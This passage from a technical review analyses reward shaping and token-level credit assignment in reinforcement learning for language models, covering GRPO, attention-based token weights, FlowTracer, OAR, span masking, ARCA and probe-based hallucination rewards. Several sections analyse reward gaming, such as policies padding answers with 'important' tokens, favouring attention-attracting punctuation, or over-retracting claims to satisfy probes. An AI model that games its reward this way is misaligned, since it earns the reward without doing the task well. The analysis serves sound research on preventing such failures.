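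Chan and colleagues write the finished answer as a function of the text so far, which is accurate only if the policy always picks its most probable token. For a policy that samples, they suggest averaging over the possible completions. But that average depends on the policy, and the theorem requires the same fixed potential for all policies.

The proof also breaks the condition that the final state's potential must be zero. The attention shares add up to 1, so the final potential is $r$ and the answer's total reward is $2r$. This is harmless here, because doubling every score doesn't change the ranking of answers.

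That suggests a proof without potentials. When $\gamma = 1$, training tries to maximise the average total reward per answer. Suppose that the token rewards $r_t$ of every answer add up to $c$ times its original score, with the same positive $c$ for all answers. Then for any policy $\pi$,

$$J'(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] = c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] = c\,J(\pi)$$

where $J$ and $J'$ are the average totals under the original and divided rewards. Every policy's average changes by the same factor, so the best policy stays the best. It doesn't matter which tokens receive the reward, or whether the division used later text.

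*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this result. It calls two decision processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. Such processes have the same best policies, even if rewards depend on more than the current state and action.

Cao and colleagues' proof is an equal-total argument. They show that each answer's Shapley values add up to its original score, and they cite the potential-based theorem but never construct a potential. The proof assumes that a completely blank answer scores zero. Shapley values divide the difference between the full score and the blank score, so the totals would no longer match if the blank score varied with the answer's length. Koo and colleagues construct a potential from the complete text, as Chan and colleagues do. But Koo and colleagues'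 softmax shares add up to 1, so the equal-total argument covers their method too.

The simpler argument also applies at $\beta = 1$, when attention divides the entire score. The total is still $r$, so the best policy is the same. Chan and colleagues write that their proposition would not hold in this case.

The value of $c$ can matter in practice because training usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Doubling the reward without doubling the penalty would let the policy move further from that model. Chan and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by mixing the attention-based and original rewards so that $c = 1$.

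### What PPO, discounting and normalisation change

The equal-total argument assumes that training uses an answer's whole reward. PPO estimates a token's advantage only from the rewards at that token or later. This is normally safe, since the choice of a later token can't change an earlier reward. But if the way the reward is divided among tokens depends on the finished answer, a later choice can change earlier rewards, and PPO leaves that change out of the later token's advantage.

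Suppose the policy has written "A deeply moving" and is choosing the last word.

| Last word | Total score | Attention share of last word | Its reward at β = 1 | Its reward at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| story | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

The answer ending in "film" has the higher score, but at $\beta = 1$ most of that score goes to the earlier words, so PPO would make "story" more likely. The value network can't correct this because it makes a single prediction for the text before the choice. Keeping half of the score at the end makes PPO favor "film", as does any $\beta$ below two-thirds in this example.

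A true potential doesn't cause this problem. Klassen explains in slides that it lowers the expected future reward of every possible next action by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so their order stays the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered attribution methods that use later parts of a sequence, but preferred to predict the final score at every step and use the change in the prediction as the reward. If each prediction uses only the text so far and the final prediction equals the actual score, this is a form of potential-based shaping.

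It is unclear how much the problem matters in practice. In Chan and colleagues' film-review experiment, the average reward rose steadily as they increased $\beta$, and it may have been highest at $\beta = 1$. The distortion evidently did not cancel the benefits of earlier feedback on that task.

Discounting causes a different problem, because it makes the timing of a reward matter. Take two ten-token answers with scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. If both scores arrive at the last token, they are worth 0.39 and 0.31 from the start of the answer. If the 0.8 arrives at the first token instead, it keeps its full value, so the worse answer is worth more than the better one. Potential-based shaping accounts for this by including $\gamma$ in its formula, but dividing a score among tokens while keeping the same total does not. Chan et al., Koo et al. and Cao et al. all set $\gamma$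 to 1, which removes discounting.

Normalising rewards token by token can also change the totals. For example, subtracting the batch's average token reward from every token lowers the totals of long answers more than those of short ones when that average is positive. If the average is 0.05, a four-token answer's total falls from 1.0 to 0.8, while a twenty-token answer's falls from 1.2 to 0.2, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. Dividing every reward in the batch by the same positive number would not change the answers' ranking. Chan and colleagues left reward normalisation off.

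Ordinary GRPO uses only the total reward for each answer, so dividing the same total differently among the tokens has no effect. Adding even a very small shaping reward does affect training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. If four attempts at a task all fail, every advantage is zero without shaping. With shaping totals of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the advantages become about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. Making the shaping reward ten times smaller would leave these advantages almost unchanged.

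*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a shaping reward that changed what language-model agents learned. The reward was the change in how accurately the policy predicted its next observation. Its total was bounded because the intermediate terms cancelled, but it could still dominate the advantages when every attempt in a group failed. The theorem did not guarantee that the best policy would stay the same, because the potential depended on the policy's own predictions. Training collapsed into behaviour that was optimal for prediction, while comparison runs without the shaping reward never collapsed.

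### How a bonus changes the best policy

A bonus for "important" tokens increases an answer's total reward instead of dividing that reward among its tokens. For example, training might add 0.1 to the verifier's reward for each token that an internal signal marks as important.

| Answer | Verifier's reward | Important tokens | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
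| Wrong and elaborate | 0 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the policy has to choose between these two answers, the bonus gives the wrong one a higher reward. A correct answer with 15 important tokens would earn 2.5, so being correct still increases the reward if the policy can also include that many important tokens. On hard problems it often can't do both, and adding important tokens is then a more reliable way to increase the reward than solving the problem. Even on easy problems, the policy can increase its reward by padding correct answers.

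Potential-based shaping can make this bonus safe. Suppose the potential is 0.1 times the number of important tokens so far, as marked by a signal that depends only on the text already written, and it is set to zero when the answer ends. The wrong answer then gains 1.5 along the way and loses 1.5 at the end. The policy still gets early feedback, but the totals are again 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one.

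Wu and colleagues' method for mathematics gives every token the full score of its step, so an eight-token step with a score of 0.8 receives 6.8 in total, while a four-token step with the same score receives 3.6. The total depends on length as well as quality, so neither the theorem nor the equal-total argument applies to it.

### How reweighting advantages can mislead

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes methods that change the reward from methods that change the advantage computed from it. Multiplying advantages by token weights, which is a method of the second kind, can reverse which choice the policy learns to prefer. This can happen even when the weights are positive and so, unlike a bonus, can never make a sample's negative advantage positive.

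Suppose that action $a$ leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and action $b$ does so 40% of the time. The baseline is 0.5, so a success has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure −0.5. Without weights, the expected advantages are

$$a:\ 0.6(0.5) - 0.4(0.5) = 0.1 \qquad b:\ 0.4(0.5) - 0.6(0.5) = -0.1$$

The update correctly favours $a$. Now suppose that successes after $b$ get a weight of 3 and everything else gets a weight of 1. This could happen if successful answers containing $b$ tend to refer back to it, and the weights measure how much attention it receives from later tokens. The expected advantage of $a$ is still 0.1, but for $b$ it becomes

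$$0.4(3)(0.5) - 0.6(0.5) = 0.3$$

The policy now learns to prefer $b$, and further training doesn't correct this. As the policy chooses $b$ more often, the average reward falls towards 0.4. If the baseline falls with it, the gap between the two weighted advantages grows from 0.2 to 0.28. Training ends with a policy that succeeds 40% of the time, although 60% was achievable.

The weight distorts the update because it depends on what happened after the choice. A weight that depends only on the text before the choice multiplies both expected advantages by the same number. With a weight of 3, they become 0.3 for $a$ and −0.3 for $b$, so the update is larger but still favours $a$. The entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities can serve as such a weight, because the policy computes those probabilities before drawing the token.

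A weight may also depend on the chosen token, as long as it doesn't depend on anything that comes later. Such a weight keeps the sign of each token's expected advantage, but it can change how quickly the policy moves towards one good token rather than another.

These weights are safer, but they don't guarantee the same final policy. A language model uses the same parameters at every position, so a large update at one position can affect choices elsewhere. If the policy can't do well everywhere, the weights influence where it does well. A weight of zero stops a position from contributing to learning.

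### What the guarantee leaves open

These results concern the best possible policy, which training may never reach. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based training isn't guaranteed to find it, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that learning with their method may settle on a policy that isn't optimal. In the film-review experiment, splitting the single reward equally among the tokens left the best policy unchanged but led to a lower average reward during training. Dividing the reward poorly can therefore give worse results than not dividing it when training is limited.

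Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* studies simpler learners that estimate the future reward for each action in each state. For these learners, adding potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as starting the estimates at different values. Learning is therefore faster with a good potential and slower with a bad one, whose mistaken estimates the learner has to correct. Klassen's slides describe the ideal case, in which the potential equals the best future reward available from each state. The learner then has very little left to learn, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task.

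Dividing a reward among tokens without changing its total also preserves any mistakes in the original reward. If a reward model gives 1.2 to a fluent wrong answer and 1.0 to a correct one, the wrong answer still gets the higher reward however those totals are divided.

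## Weighting tokens by the policy's own attention and by their effect on the answer

When a verifier checks the final answer, there is no reward model whose attention or gradients could show which words mattered. Several research groups have used the policy itself instead. They keep the verifier's reward and multiply GRPO's advantage by a separate weight for each token:

$$A_{i,t} = w_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i$$

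Giving every token a weight of 1 yields ordinary GRPO. A weight of 1.5 makes a token's contribution to the update 50% larger, in the direction the verifier's reward already sets. The weight can depend on how uncertain the policy was at that token, how much attention the token later received, or how much the final answer changes without it. Weights that depend on later text can steer training towards a worse policy, as the previous section explained, so the argument for using them depends on experimental results.

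### Training only on the uncertain tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the policy's entropy on more than a million tokens that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote in answer to AIME problems. About half the tokens had entropy below 0.01, so the policy was almost certain of them, and 20% had entropy above 0.672. The highest-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "thus", after which the reasoning could go in several directions. The lowest-entropy tokens were word endings and fragments of code or formulas.

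Researchers tested whether the uncertain (high-entropy) positions matter more by changing the sampling temperature at only some positions. Lowering it at the high-entropy positions hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the low-entropy positions could make the model write nonsense.

They then gave a weight of 1 to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and 0 to the rest. The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, skips questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Qwen3-32B gained 7.7 points on AIME 2024, reaching 63.5%, and 11.0 points on AIME 2025, reaching 56.7%. Qwen3-14B gained about 5 points on each, while Qwen3-8B did about as well as when trained on every token. Training on the other 80% made the models much worse.

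The signal changed little during training, even though it depends on the policy. After 1,360 steps, the trained and original 14B models still agreed on 87% of the top-20% positions.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why dropping tokens the policy is certain about might do little harm. It defines a token's credit as the change in the policy's probabilities once the final reward is known, and shows that entropy sets an upper limit on that credit. Suppose the policy is evenly split between "42" and "48", and 95% of continuations from "42" end correctly, against 30% from "48". Then "42" appears in 76% of the right answers and 7% of the wrong ones. The mutual information between token and reward, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is 0.26, below the entropy limit of 0.69. For a stylistic choice with the same entropy, such as "so" or "thus",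 the mutual information could be zero. Entropy also doesn't indicate whether the token should become more or less likely.

### Tokens that later text attends to

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, start by sorting the policy's attention heads according to how far back they attend on average. They call the 30% with the shortest reach local heads and the 30% with the longest reach global heads, and average the attention weights within each group. If $\bar{A}^{loc}_{t,s}$ is the local heads' average attention from token $t$ to an earlier token $s$, the Windowed Average Attention Distance is

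$$\text{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \bar{A}^{loc}_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\,W)$$

with $W$ set to 10. Suppose a token puts 0.7 of its attention on the previous token, 0.2 on the one before that and 0.1 on a token 40 places back. Its WAAD is 0.7 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 2.1, because the last distance counts as 10.

The other measure, Future Attention Influence, is the average attention that token $s$ receives from the global heads at later positions:

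$$\text{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}(s)|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}(s)} \bar{A}^{glob}_{t,s}$$

During training, $\mathcal{T}(s)$ covers the positions from 10 to 50 tokens after $s$.

Within a stock phrase such as "by the way", the local heads attend mostly to the previous word or two, so WAAD is low. It peaks where a new phrase begins, at what Li, Dong and colleagues call a preplan token. They call a token with a high FAI, such as an intermediate result that later steps use, an anchor. They describe a pattern in which a preplan token introduces a step and an anchor coincides with it or follows it. On 70 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 53% of FAI peaks fit this pattern, compared with 37% when the positions were shuffled.

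They also replaced single tokens with other likely candidates and let Qwen3-4B-Base continue. In one answer beginning "To determine how much Terry spends on yogurt", replacing the high-FAI token "much" with "long" led the model to solve a different problem and get the answer wrong. Replacing the low-FAI word "over" with "in" before "30 days" changed nothing else. Across the 70 problems, the old and new continuations shared 53% of their content words after a change at a high-FAI position and 63% after one at a low-FAI position. These percentages measure changes in wording, which often leave the answer the same.

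Training uses these measures in three ways.

| Scheme | Tokens with extra weight | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Local-chunk | The 40% with the largest change in WAAD before the next token | 1.5 |
| Global-anchor | The 40% with the highest FAI | 1.5 |
| Coupled | The same anchors, but one with a low WAAD soon after a preplan token gives part of its extra 0.5 to that token | Between 1 and 1.5 |

All other tokens keep a weight of 1. The coupled scheme is there because the words just before an anchor may largely determine it, in which case the useful decision came earlier. The extra weight applies only to answers with a nonnegative advantage, so worse-than-average answers get the usual penalty, with every token weighted equally.

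Fast training software discards attention weights to save memory, so the method needs an extra copy of the policy, updated after every training step. That copy processes each finished answer in one pass and records attention from five layers in the middle third of the network. The pass takes little time compared with generating the answer token by token.

The mathematics columns below give average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500 and OlympiadBench, with the maximum length in tokens. In Countdown, the 4B model has to combine four numbers to reach a target number.

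| Weighting | Qwen3-4B, 1K | Qwen3-8B, 1K | Qwen3-4B, 8K | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 | 52.6 |
| Random tokens | 37.1 | 39.6 | 44.7 | 55.0 |
| High-entropy tokens | 37.2 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 57.7 |
| Local-chunk | 38.6 | 41.3 | 47.2 | 59.9 |
| Global-anchor | 38.2 | 42.1 | 47.1 | 60.4 |
| Coupled | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 63.1 |

The coupled scheme gained 2.1 to 3.8 points in mathematics and 10.5 in Countdown. On CrossThink-QA, a set of questions from many subjects, it raised accuracy from 48.0% to 50.1%. The weak results for entropy don't contradict Wang, Yu and colleagues, who also found no clear gain with an 8B model and who ignored the low-entropy tokens altogether.

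Giving the extra weight to the bottom 40% of tokens in the coupled scheme cut the 8B average to 32.5, so the ranking contains information. The average was 40.6 when the top 20% got the extra weight, 43.2 with the top 40% and 40.2 with the top 60%. This sharp peak suggests that some of the reported gain comes from picking the best setting on the same benchmarks used to report it.

The summary of *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* for the ICML 2026 conference adds that the method works across several model families.

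### Tracing attention from the question to the answer

A token can receive attention from steps that the model later abandons. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, introduces FlowTracer, which is designed to count only the attention that leads to the answer. It treats tokens as points in a network. The link from token $i$ to a later token $k$ has weight $W_{ik}$, which is the attention from $k$ to $i$ averaged over heads and middle layers.

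The calculation first works backwards. Tokens in the final answer have a reach of 1, and every earlier token has a reach of

$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k)$$

A token that only dead ends attend to has a reach near zero. FlowTracer then rescales the links:

$$W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

The links leaving each token now add up to 1. Finally, one unit of flow starts at the question, split equally among its tokens, and moves forward along the rescaled links. A token's flow is the share that passes through it.

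Take a one-token question, two intermediate tokens $a$ and $b$, and a one-token answer. The answer puts 0.5 of its attention on $a$, 0.1 on $b$ and 0.4 on the question. Token $a$ puts 0.6 on the question, and $b$ puts 0.3 on the question and none on $a$. The reach of $a$ is 0.5, that of $b$ is 0.1, and that of the question is 0.6(0.5) + 0.3(0.1) + 0.4 = 0.73. So 41% of the flow from the question passes through $a$, 4% passes through $b$ and 55% goes directly to the answer. Token $a$ puts twice as much attention on the question as $b$ does, but it carries ten times as much of the flow.

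The 40% of tokens with the most flow get a weight of 1.5, in both right and wrong answers. The extra pass and the flow calculation make each training step 2.1–4.5% longer.

With a 1K limit, FlowTracer averaged 39.4 on the five mathematics benchmarks with the 4B model and 43.4 with the 8B model, compared with 37.1 and 39.4 for GRPO. With an 8K limit, it averaged 48.6 and 52.5, compared with 44.8 and 50.3 for GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 7.7 to 9.1 on an easier set of benchmarks, but scores that low provide little evidence about strong reasoning.

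FlowTracer improves on simpler attention weights by less than the comparison in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* implies. The paper's "Attention" baseline has the same scores as the local-chunk scheme in mathematics and the global-anchor scheme in the other tasks. FlowTracer leads the stronger coupled scheme by 0.2 points in both 1K mathematics settings and by 0.1 on Countdown and CrossThink-QA. The lead is 1.3 points on the 4B model with an 8K limit, which fits the idea that tracing whole paths helps more in long answers.

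Blocking attention to some tokens while the model regenerated its answer gave better evidence that the flow is relevant. Blocking the 20% of tokens with the most flow changed the final answer in 45.9% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for those with the least flow.

Many of the high-flow tokens are punctuation marks and line breaks. Dong and colleagues ranked these delimiters separately from the other tokens and trained with extra weight on the top 40% of each type. Giving extra weight only to delimiters raised the 4B model's average to 38.8, and giving it only to words, numbers and symbols raised it to 37.6, compared with 37.1 for GRPO and 39.4 for the full method. It is hard to explain why delimiters help so much. A full stop may hold information about the whole step before it, but the update changes only how likely the policy is to write a full stop there. Perhaps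 delimiters help because it matters where a step ends.

The results are also sensitive to the size of the weight. Raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 reduced the average from 39.4 to 33.3, well below GRPO's. Using the flow itself as the weight reduced the average to 28.7, because a few tokens carry most of the flow.

### Changing a token and checking the answer

Heavy attention still doesn't prove that a token affected the answer. Outcome-grounded Advantage Reshaping (OAR), the method that Li, Kang and colleagues propose as an alternative to entropy, measures the effect by changing the text. In its more accurate version, OAR-P, a padding token replaces one token at a time. The policy then recomputes its probabilities for the final answer, and the token's importance is

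$$I_t = D_{KL}\big(P \,\|\, P^{(t)}\big)$$

where $P$ and $P^{(t)}$ are the probabilities before and after the replacement. The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and replacing "42" lowers the probability of "102" from 0.9 to 0.5. The importance of "42" is then 0.37.

This takes one extra pass for every token. Training takes 4.2 times as long per token as GRPO when the passes run in parallel, and 18.7 times as long when they run one after another. OAR-G, the faster version, adds a little random noise to all the token embeddings at once and measures how much the answer's probabilities change. A single backward pass gives the gradient $g_t$ of that change with respect to each embedding $e_t$, and the token's importance is $|g_t \cdot e_t|$. Training with OAR-G takes 1.4 times as long as GRPO.

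OAR takes logarithms of the scores and rescales them within each answer, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Tokens below a threshold $\tau$ lose weight and those above it gain:

$$\omega_t = \begin{cases} \hat{I}_t/\tau & \hat{I}_t < \tau \\[2pt] 1 + \beta\,\dfrac{\hat{I}_t-\tau}{1-\tau} & \hat{I}_t \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

The main experiments set $\tau = 0.4$ and $\beta = 2$. The method's last step rescales the weights to average 1, so it moves credit between tokens without changing the total. The calculation below uses four tokens with made-up scores.

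| Token | Score | Weight before rescaling | Final weight | Advantage in a right answer | Advantage in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Then | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.89 | +0.89 | −0.89 |
| = | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.44 | +0.44 | −0.44 |
| 42 | 1.0 | 3 | 2.67 | +2.67 | −2.67 |

GRPO would have given all four tokens +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one. OAR weights each token by its influence on the policy's answer, whether or not that answer is right. When the answer is right, the influential "42" gets most of the credit, which seems sensible. But "42" was also a correct step in the first section's wrong answer of 92, and if it strongly influenced that answer, OAR would penalize it 2.67 times as heavily as GRPO.

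On average, OAR still helped. In the table below, the 7B columns average eight scores from AIME, AMC, MATH500 and GSM8K, some pass@1 and some pass@32. The 1.5B column averages three scores.

| Weighting | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy bonus | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
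| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

OAR-G kept most of the benefit and took a third of the time. Both versions were also better than entropy at finding tokens where substituting the policy's second choice changed whether the answer was right.

OAR-G's accuracy depended on the threshold $\tau$. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, accuracy was 78.1% at $\tau = 0.3$ but 74.2% at $\tau = 0.7$, below GRPO's 75.8%. Boosting every token in proportion to its score, without suppressing any, made training unstable and reduced accuracy to 61.3%.

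### Masking whole steps

Single tokens are awkward units for this kind of test, because "23" or "+" means little alone. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, mask whole spans, such as "23 + 45 = 68". A pattern matcher finds up to ten calculations or sentences in each answer, and padding tokens replace one span at a time. The span's importance is the drop in the log-probability of the final answer $a$:

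$$I(s_k) = \log P(a \mid x, r) - \log P(a \mid x, r_{-s_k})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r$ is the reasoning and $r_{-s_k}$ is the reasoning without span $k$. The method rescales importance within each answer and converts it to weights from 0.5 to 4. Text outside the spans gets a weight of 1 and the final answer gets 1.5. Training takes 32–74% longer.

Khandoga and colleagues trained three small models on GSM8K with DAPO, using three random seeds for each setting. They also tried inverted weights, which favour the least important spans.

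| Weighting | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 86.7 ± 0.2 | 78.9 ± 0.3 |
| None (DAPO) | 83.4 ± 0.6 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 78.2 ± 0.6 |
| Random | 82.5 ± 0.5 | 85.8 ± 0.8 | 78.1 ± 0.6 |
| Inverted | 81.9 ± 0.9 | 85.3 ± 0.3 | 76.4 ± 1.5 |

The gains over DAPO are about one point, and only the gain on Qwen2.5-3B is statistically significant at the end of training. But importance weights scored highest and inverted weights lowest on all three models, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

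On MBPP+, a set of programming problems, the method had no clear benefit. Its best pass rate was 53.7%, against 54.2% for DAPO. Khandoga and colleagues suggest this is because many parts of a program must all be right, whereas a word problem often depends on one or two calculations. Their pattern matcher also matches arithmetic, so it misses loops and function calls.

Their analysis of 13,737 spans supports the concern about wrong answers. Average importance was only 6% higher in wrong answers than in right ones, so it doesn't separate good steps from bad. For 3.5% of spans, masking the text made the final answer more likely. Khandoga and colleagues link these distractors to failure because 76% of them came from wrong answers. But 83% of all spans came from wrong answers, so distractors were proportionally more common in right ones.

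Masking can also miss the importance of steps that the text repeats. In one solution, the line that calculated the final result, "36 − 10 + 2 = 28", had the lowest measured importance, probably because the next line repeated the 28.

### When the weights stop being informative

Many researchers train the policy with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices, called an adapter, alongside the large ones. In *ARCA*, Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues that this can make token weights based on output probabilities uninformative. The adapter can move the policy only a little way from the frozen model, so entropy and surprisal (the negative log-probability of the chosen token) mostly reflect the frozen model's uncertainty, and the difference between the policy's and the frozen model's log-probabilities is close to zero at every token.

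Turning such small scores into weights causes problems. Suppose three tokens have scores of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0004. Software usually adds a small constant to each score to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 0.01, the weights are 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34, and the signal is lost. Without the constant, the weights are 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67, so a tiny difference, perhaps just noise, determines which token gets most of the credit.

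To detect this, Lafuente-Mercado measures what share of the tokens effectively receives credit:

$$\frac{\text{EffN}}{T} = \frac{1}{T\sum_t w_t^2}$$

where the $T$ weights add up to 1. Equal weights give 1. If 5 tokens out of 100 share all the credit equally, the ratio is 0.05.

The proposed remedy, Adapter-Residual Credit Assignment (ARCA), compares hidden states instead. It runs the model once with the adapter and once without, and sets each token's score to the distance between the two last-layer hidden states:

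$$\alpha_t = \big\| h_t^{adapted} - h_t^{base} \big\|_2$$

The largest weights go to tokens where the adapter changes the network's internal state most. This requires one extra pass, which training already needs if it penalizes distance from the starting model.

Lafuente-Mercado compared the signals by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 100 steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, and testing it on 200 other problems. All the runs below used adapters of the same size.

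| Weighting | EffN/T | Accuracy | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.000 | 62.0% | 67.5% |
| Surprisal | 0.052 | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| Drop in entropy after the token | 0.073 | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Difference from frozen model | 0.055 | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| ARCA | 0.334 | 59.0% | 68.0% |

The signals based on output probabilities did concentrate credit on very few tokens, and ARCA spread it more widely. But weighting tokens equally gave the highest accuracy, and weighting them by the drop in entropy gave the highest pass@4 even though it concentrated credit. With one seed and 200 problems, a gap of three points is six problems, so the ranking may be due to chance.

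The experiment also can't show that LoRA caused the concentration, because every run used it. Entropy is naturally concentrated, and half the tokens in Wang, Yu and colleagues' sample had almost none. A run that trained all the weights would have helped to separate the two explanations. A large change in the hidden state also isn't necessarily useful, so ARCA might just reinforce whatever the adapter has already learned to alter. The warning about tiny scores is sound, though, and checking the ratio during training takes almost no effort.

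### Comparisons with random weights

Any uneven weighting changes the size and noise of the updates, so beating ordinary GRPO doesn't prove that a signal identifies the right tokens. In the experiments on attention, FlowTracer, OAR and span masking, the proposed methods also beat random weights. *ARCA* doesn't include this comparison. Wang, Yu and colleagues compared high-entropy tokens with low-entropy ones, which at least shows that the choice of tokens matters.

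The fairest control would shuffle a method's actual weights among the tokens of an answer, because that would change only which token gets which weight. Random selection comes close in the local-chunk, global-anchor and FlowTracer experiments, where weights take only two values. The OAR control is further off. Li, Kang and colleagues drew its random weights uniformly between 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5, so the control may also have halved the size of the updates. In the span-masking experiment, the random weights varied from token to token, while the real ones were constant within a span.

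Some of FlowTracer's control results look unreliable. For Llama-3.1-8B, the random and high-entropy rows are identical on all five benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B, a baseline that uses correlations between tokens matches the random row exactly at 1K and the high-entropy row exactly at 8K. Separate training runs are unlikely to match exactly this often, so some of these rows are probably copying errors.

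### Tokens that merely attract attention

None of these papers reports checking whether the policy learned to write tokens that merely attract attention. The verifier limits the danger, since a wrong answer can't gain a positive advantage by including such tokens. But the schemes that Li, Dong and colleagues tested could still favour them, because those schemes add weight only when the advantage is nonnegative.

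Suppose the policy can end a step with a full stop or a line break, and the choice has no effect on correctness. Half the answers are right, with an advantage of +1, and half are wrong, with an advantage of −1. If only the line break receives enough attention to get the higher weight of 1.5, which applies only in right answers, its average update is 0.5(1.5) − 0.5(1) = +0.25, while the full stop's is zero. Training would make line breaks more common without improving correctness. FlowTracer also increases the penalty in wrong answers, so the line break's updates would cancel in this example, though not if line breaks carried more flow in right answers than in wrong ones.

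Punctuation is the obvious place to look for this. Li, Dong and colleagues observed that commas, full stops and line breaks consistently attract a lot of attention, and delimiters produced most of FlowTracer's gain. Neither paper reports whether punctuation became more common during training. Accuracy on the test problems rose over the 500 or 600 training steps, so any increase in punctuation didn't cancel the benefit in that time. The published curves for the attention schemes couldn't have shown a later decline, because the smoothing formula never lets them fall.

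## Rewards from probes and small networks that read hidden states

The token weights in the previous section depend on a verifier, a program that decides whether an answer is right. No such program exists for a long answer about a medical treatment or a court case, where someone has to check each claim separately. Researchers have therefore trained small networks to score text from a language model's hidden states, and used the scores as rewards. Unlike attention weights and entropy, these networks need labelled examples, so their scores can be no better than the labels.

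### Probes that imitate a fact-checker

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes to train Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to produce fewer hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact.

They first collected expensive labels. Gemma wrote four long answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the names, dates, numbers and other checkable claims, then looked each one up on the web twice. This produced about five million labelled claims. Gemini found support for 65% of them and judged 23% false or unsupported. For the rest, it lacked information or its two verdicts disagreed.

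Next, the researchers showed Gemma each of the 1.14 million unsupported claims and asked it to maintain, correct or retract the claim. Gemma maintained 39% of them. Its attempted corrections fixed the error 15% of the time, according to Gemini's grades. Its retractions, which only have to withdraw the right claim, succeeded 69% of the time.

Four probes then learned to predict Gemini's labels from Gemma's hidden states.

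| Probe | What it estimates | Layers it reads (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 20 |
| Classification | The chance that a claim is false | 20 and 30 |
| Correction | The chance that a correction fixed the error | 20 |
| Retraction | The chance that a retraction withdrew the right claim | 20 and 30 |

These probes are more complex than the weighted sums described in the first section. The localization probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the other three use attention to combine hidden states from many tokens. On held-out data, the classification probe gave a false claim a higher score than a true one 94% of the time.

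### Turning probe scores into a reward

During training, the policy writes new answers, and the system flags any claim that the classification probe scores at 0.7 or higher. The policy then samples 32 responses to each flagged claim. In each response, it chooses one of the three actions and adds a short passage that carries it out. As in GRPO, the average reward of the 32 responses is the baseline for computing their advantages.

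A correction earns the correction probe's score, limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. A retraction earns

$$0.65 \times (p - \lambda)$$

where $p$ is the retraction probe's score, the term in brackets has the same limits, and $\lambda$ is an adjustable penalty. The factor of 0.65 makes a good correction worth more than a good retraction. A copy of Gemma with its original weights also checks the text of each response. An unreadable response earns −0.2, and one that is vague or doesn't carry out its chosen action earns nothing. These checks make it harder for the policy to earn rewards from nonsense that the probes happen to score highly.

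The penalty $\lambda$ is meant to keep retractions at about 40% of the responses. If $\hat{r}$ is their current share, the update is

$$\lambda_{n+1} = \lambda_n + 0.2\,(\hat{r} - 0.4)$$

When the share is 60%, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.04, and the reward for a retraction with a probe score of 0.9 drops from 0.59 to 0.56. The penalty keeps growing until the share falls.

Without such a penalty, the policy would probably have retracted almost everything. Before training, it successfully retracted 13% of the flagged false claims and corrected 4%. After 60 steps, successful retractions had risen to 50% and successful corrections had fallen below 3%, since withdrawing a claim doesn't require knowing the right answer. By step 96, retractions were at 21% and corrections at 10%, presumably because $\lambda$ had grown. When training ended after 360 steps, retractions were at 36% and corrections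 at 17%.

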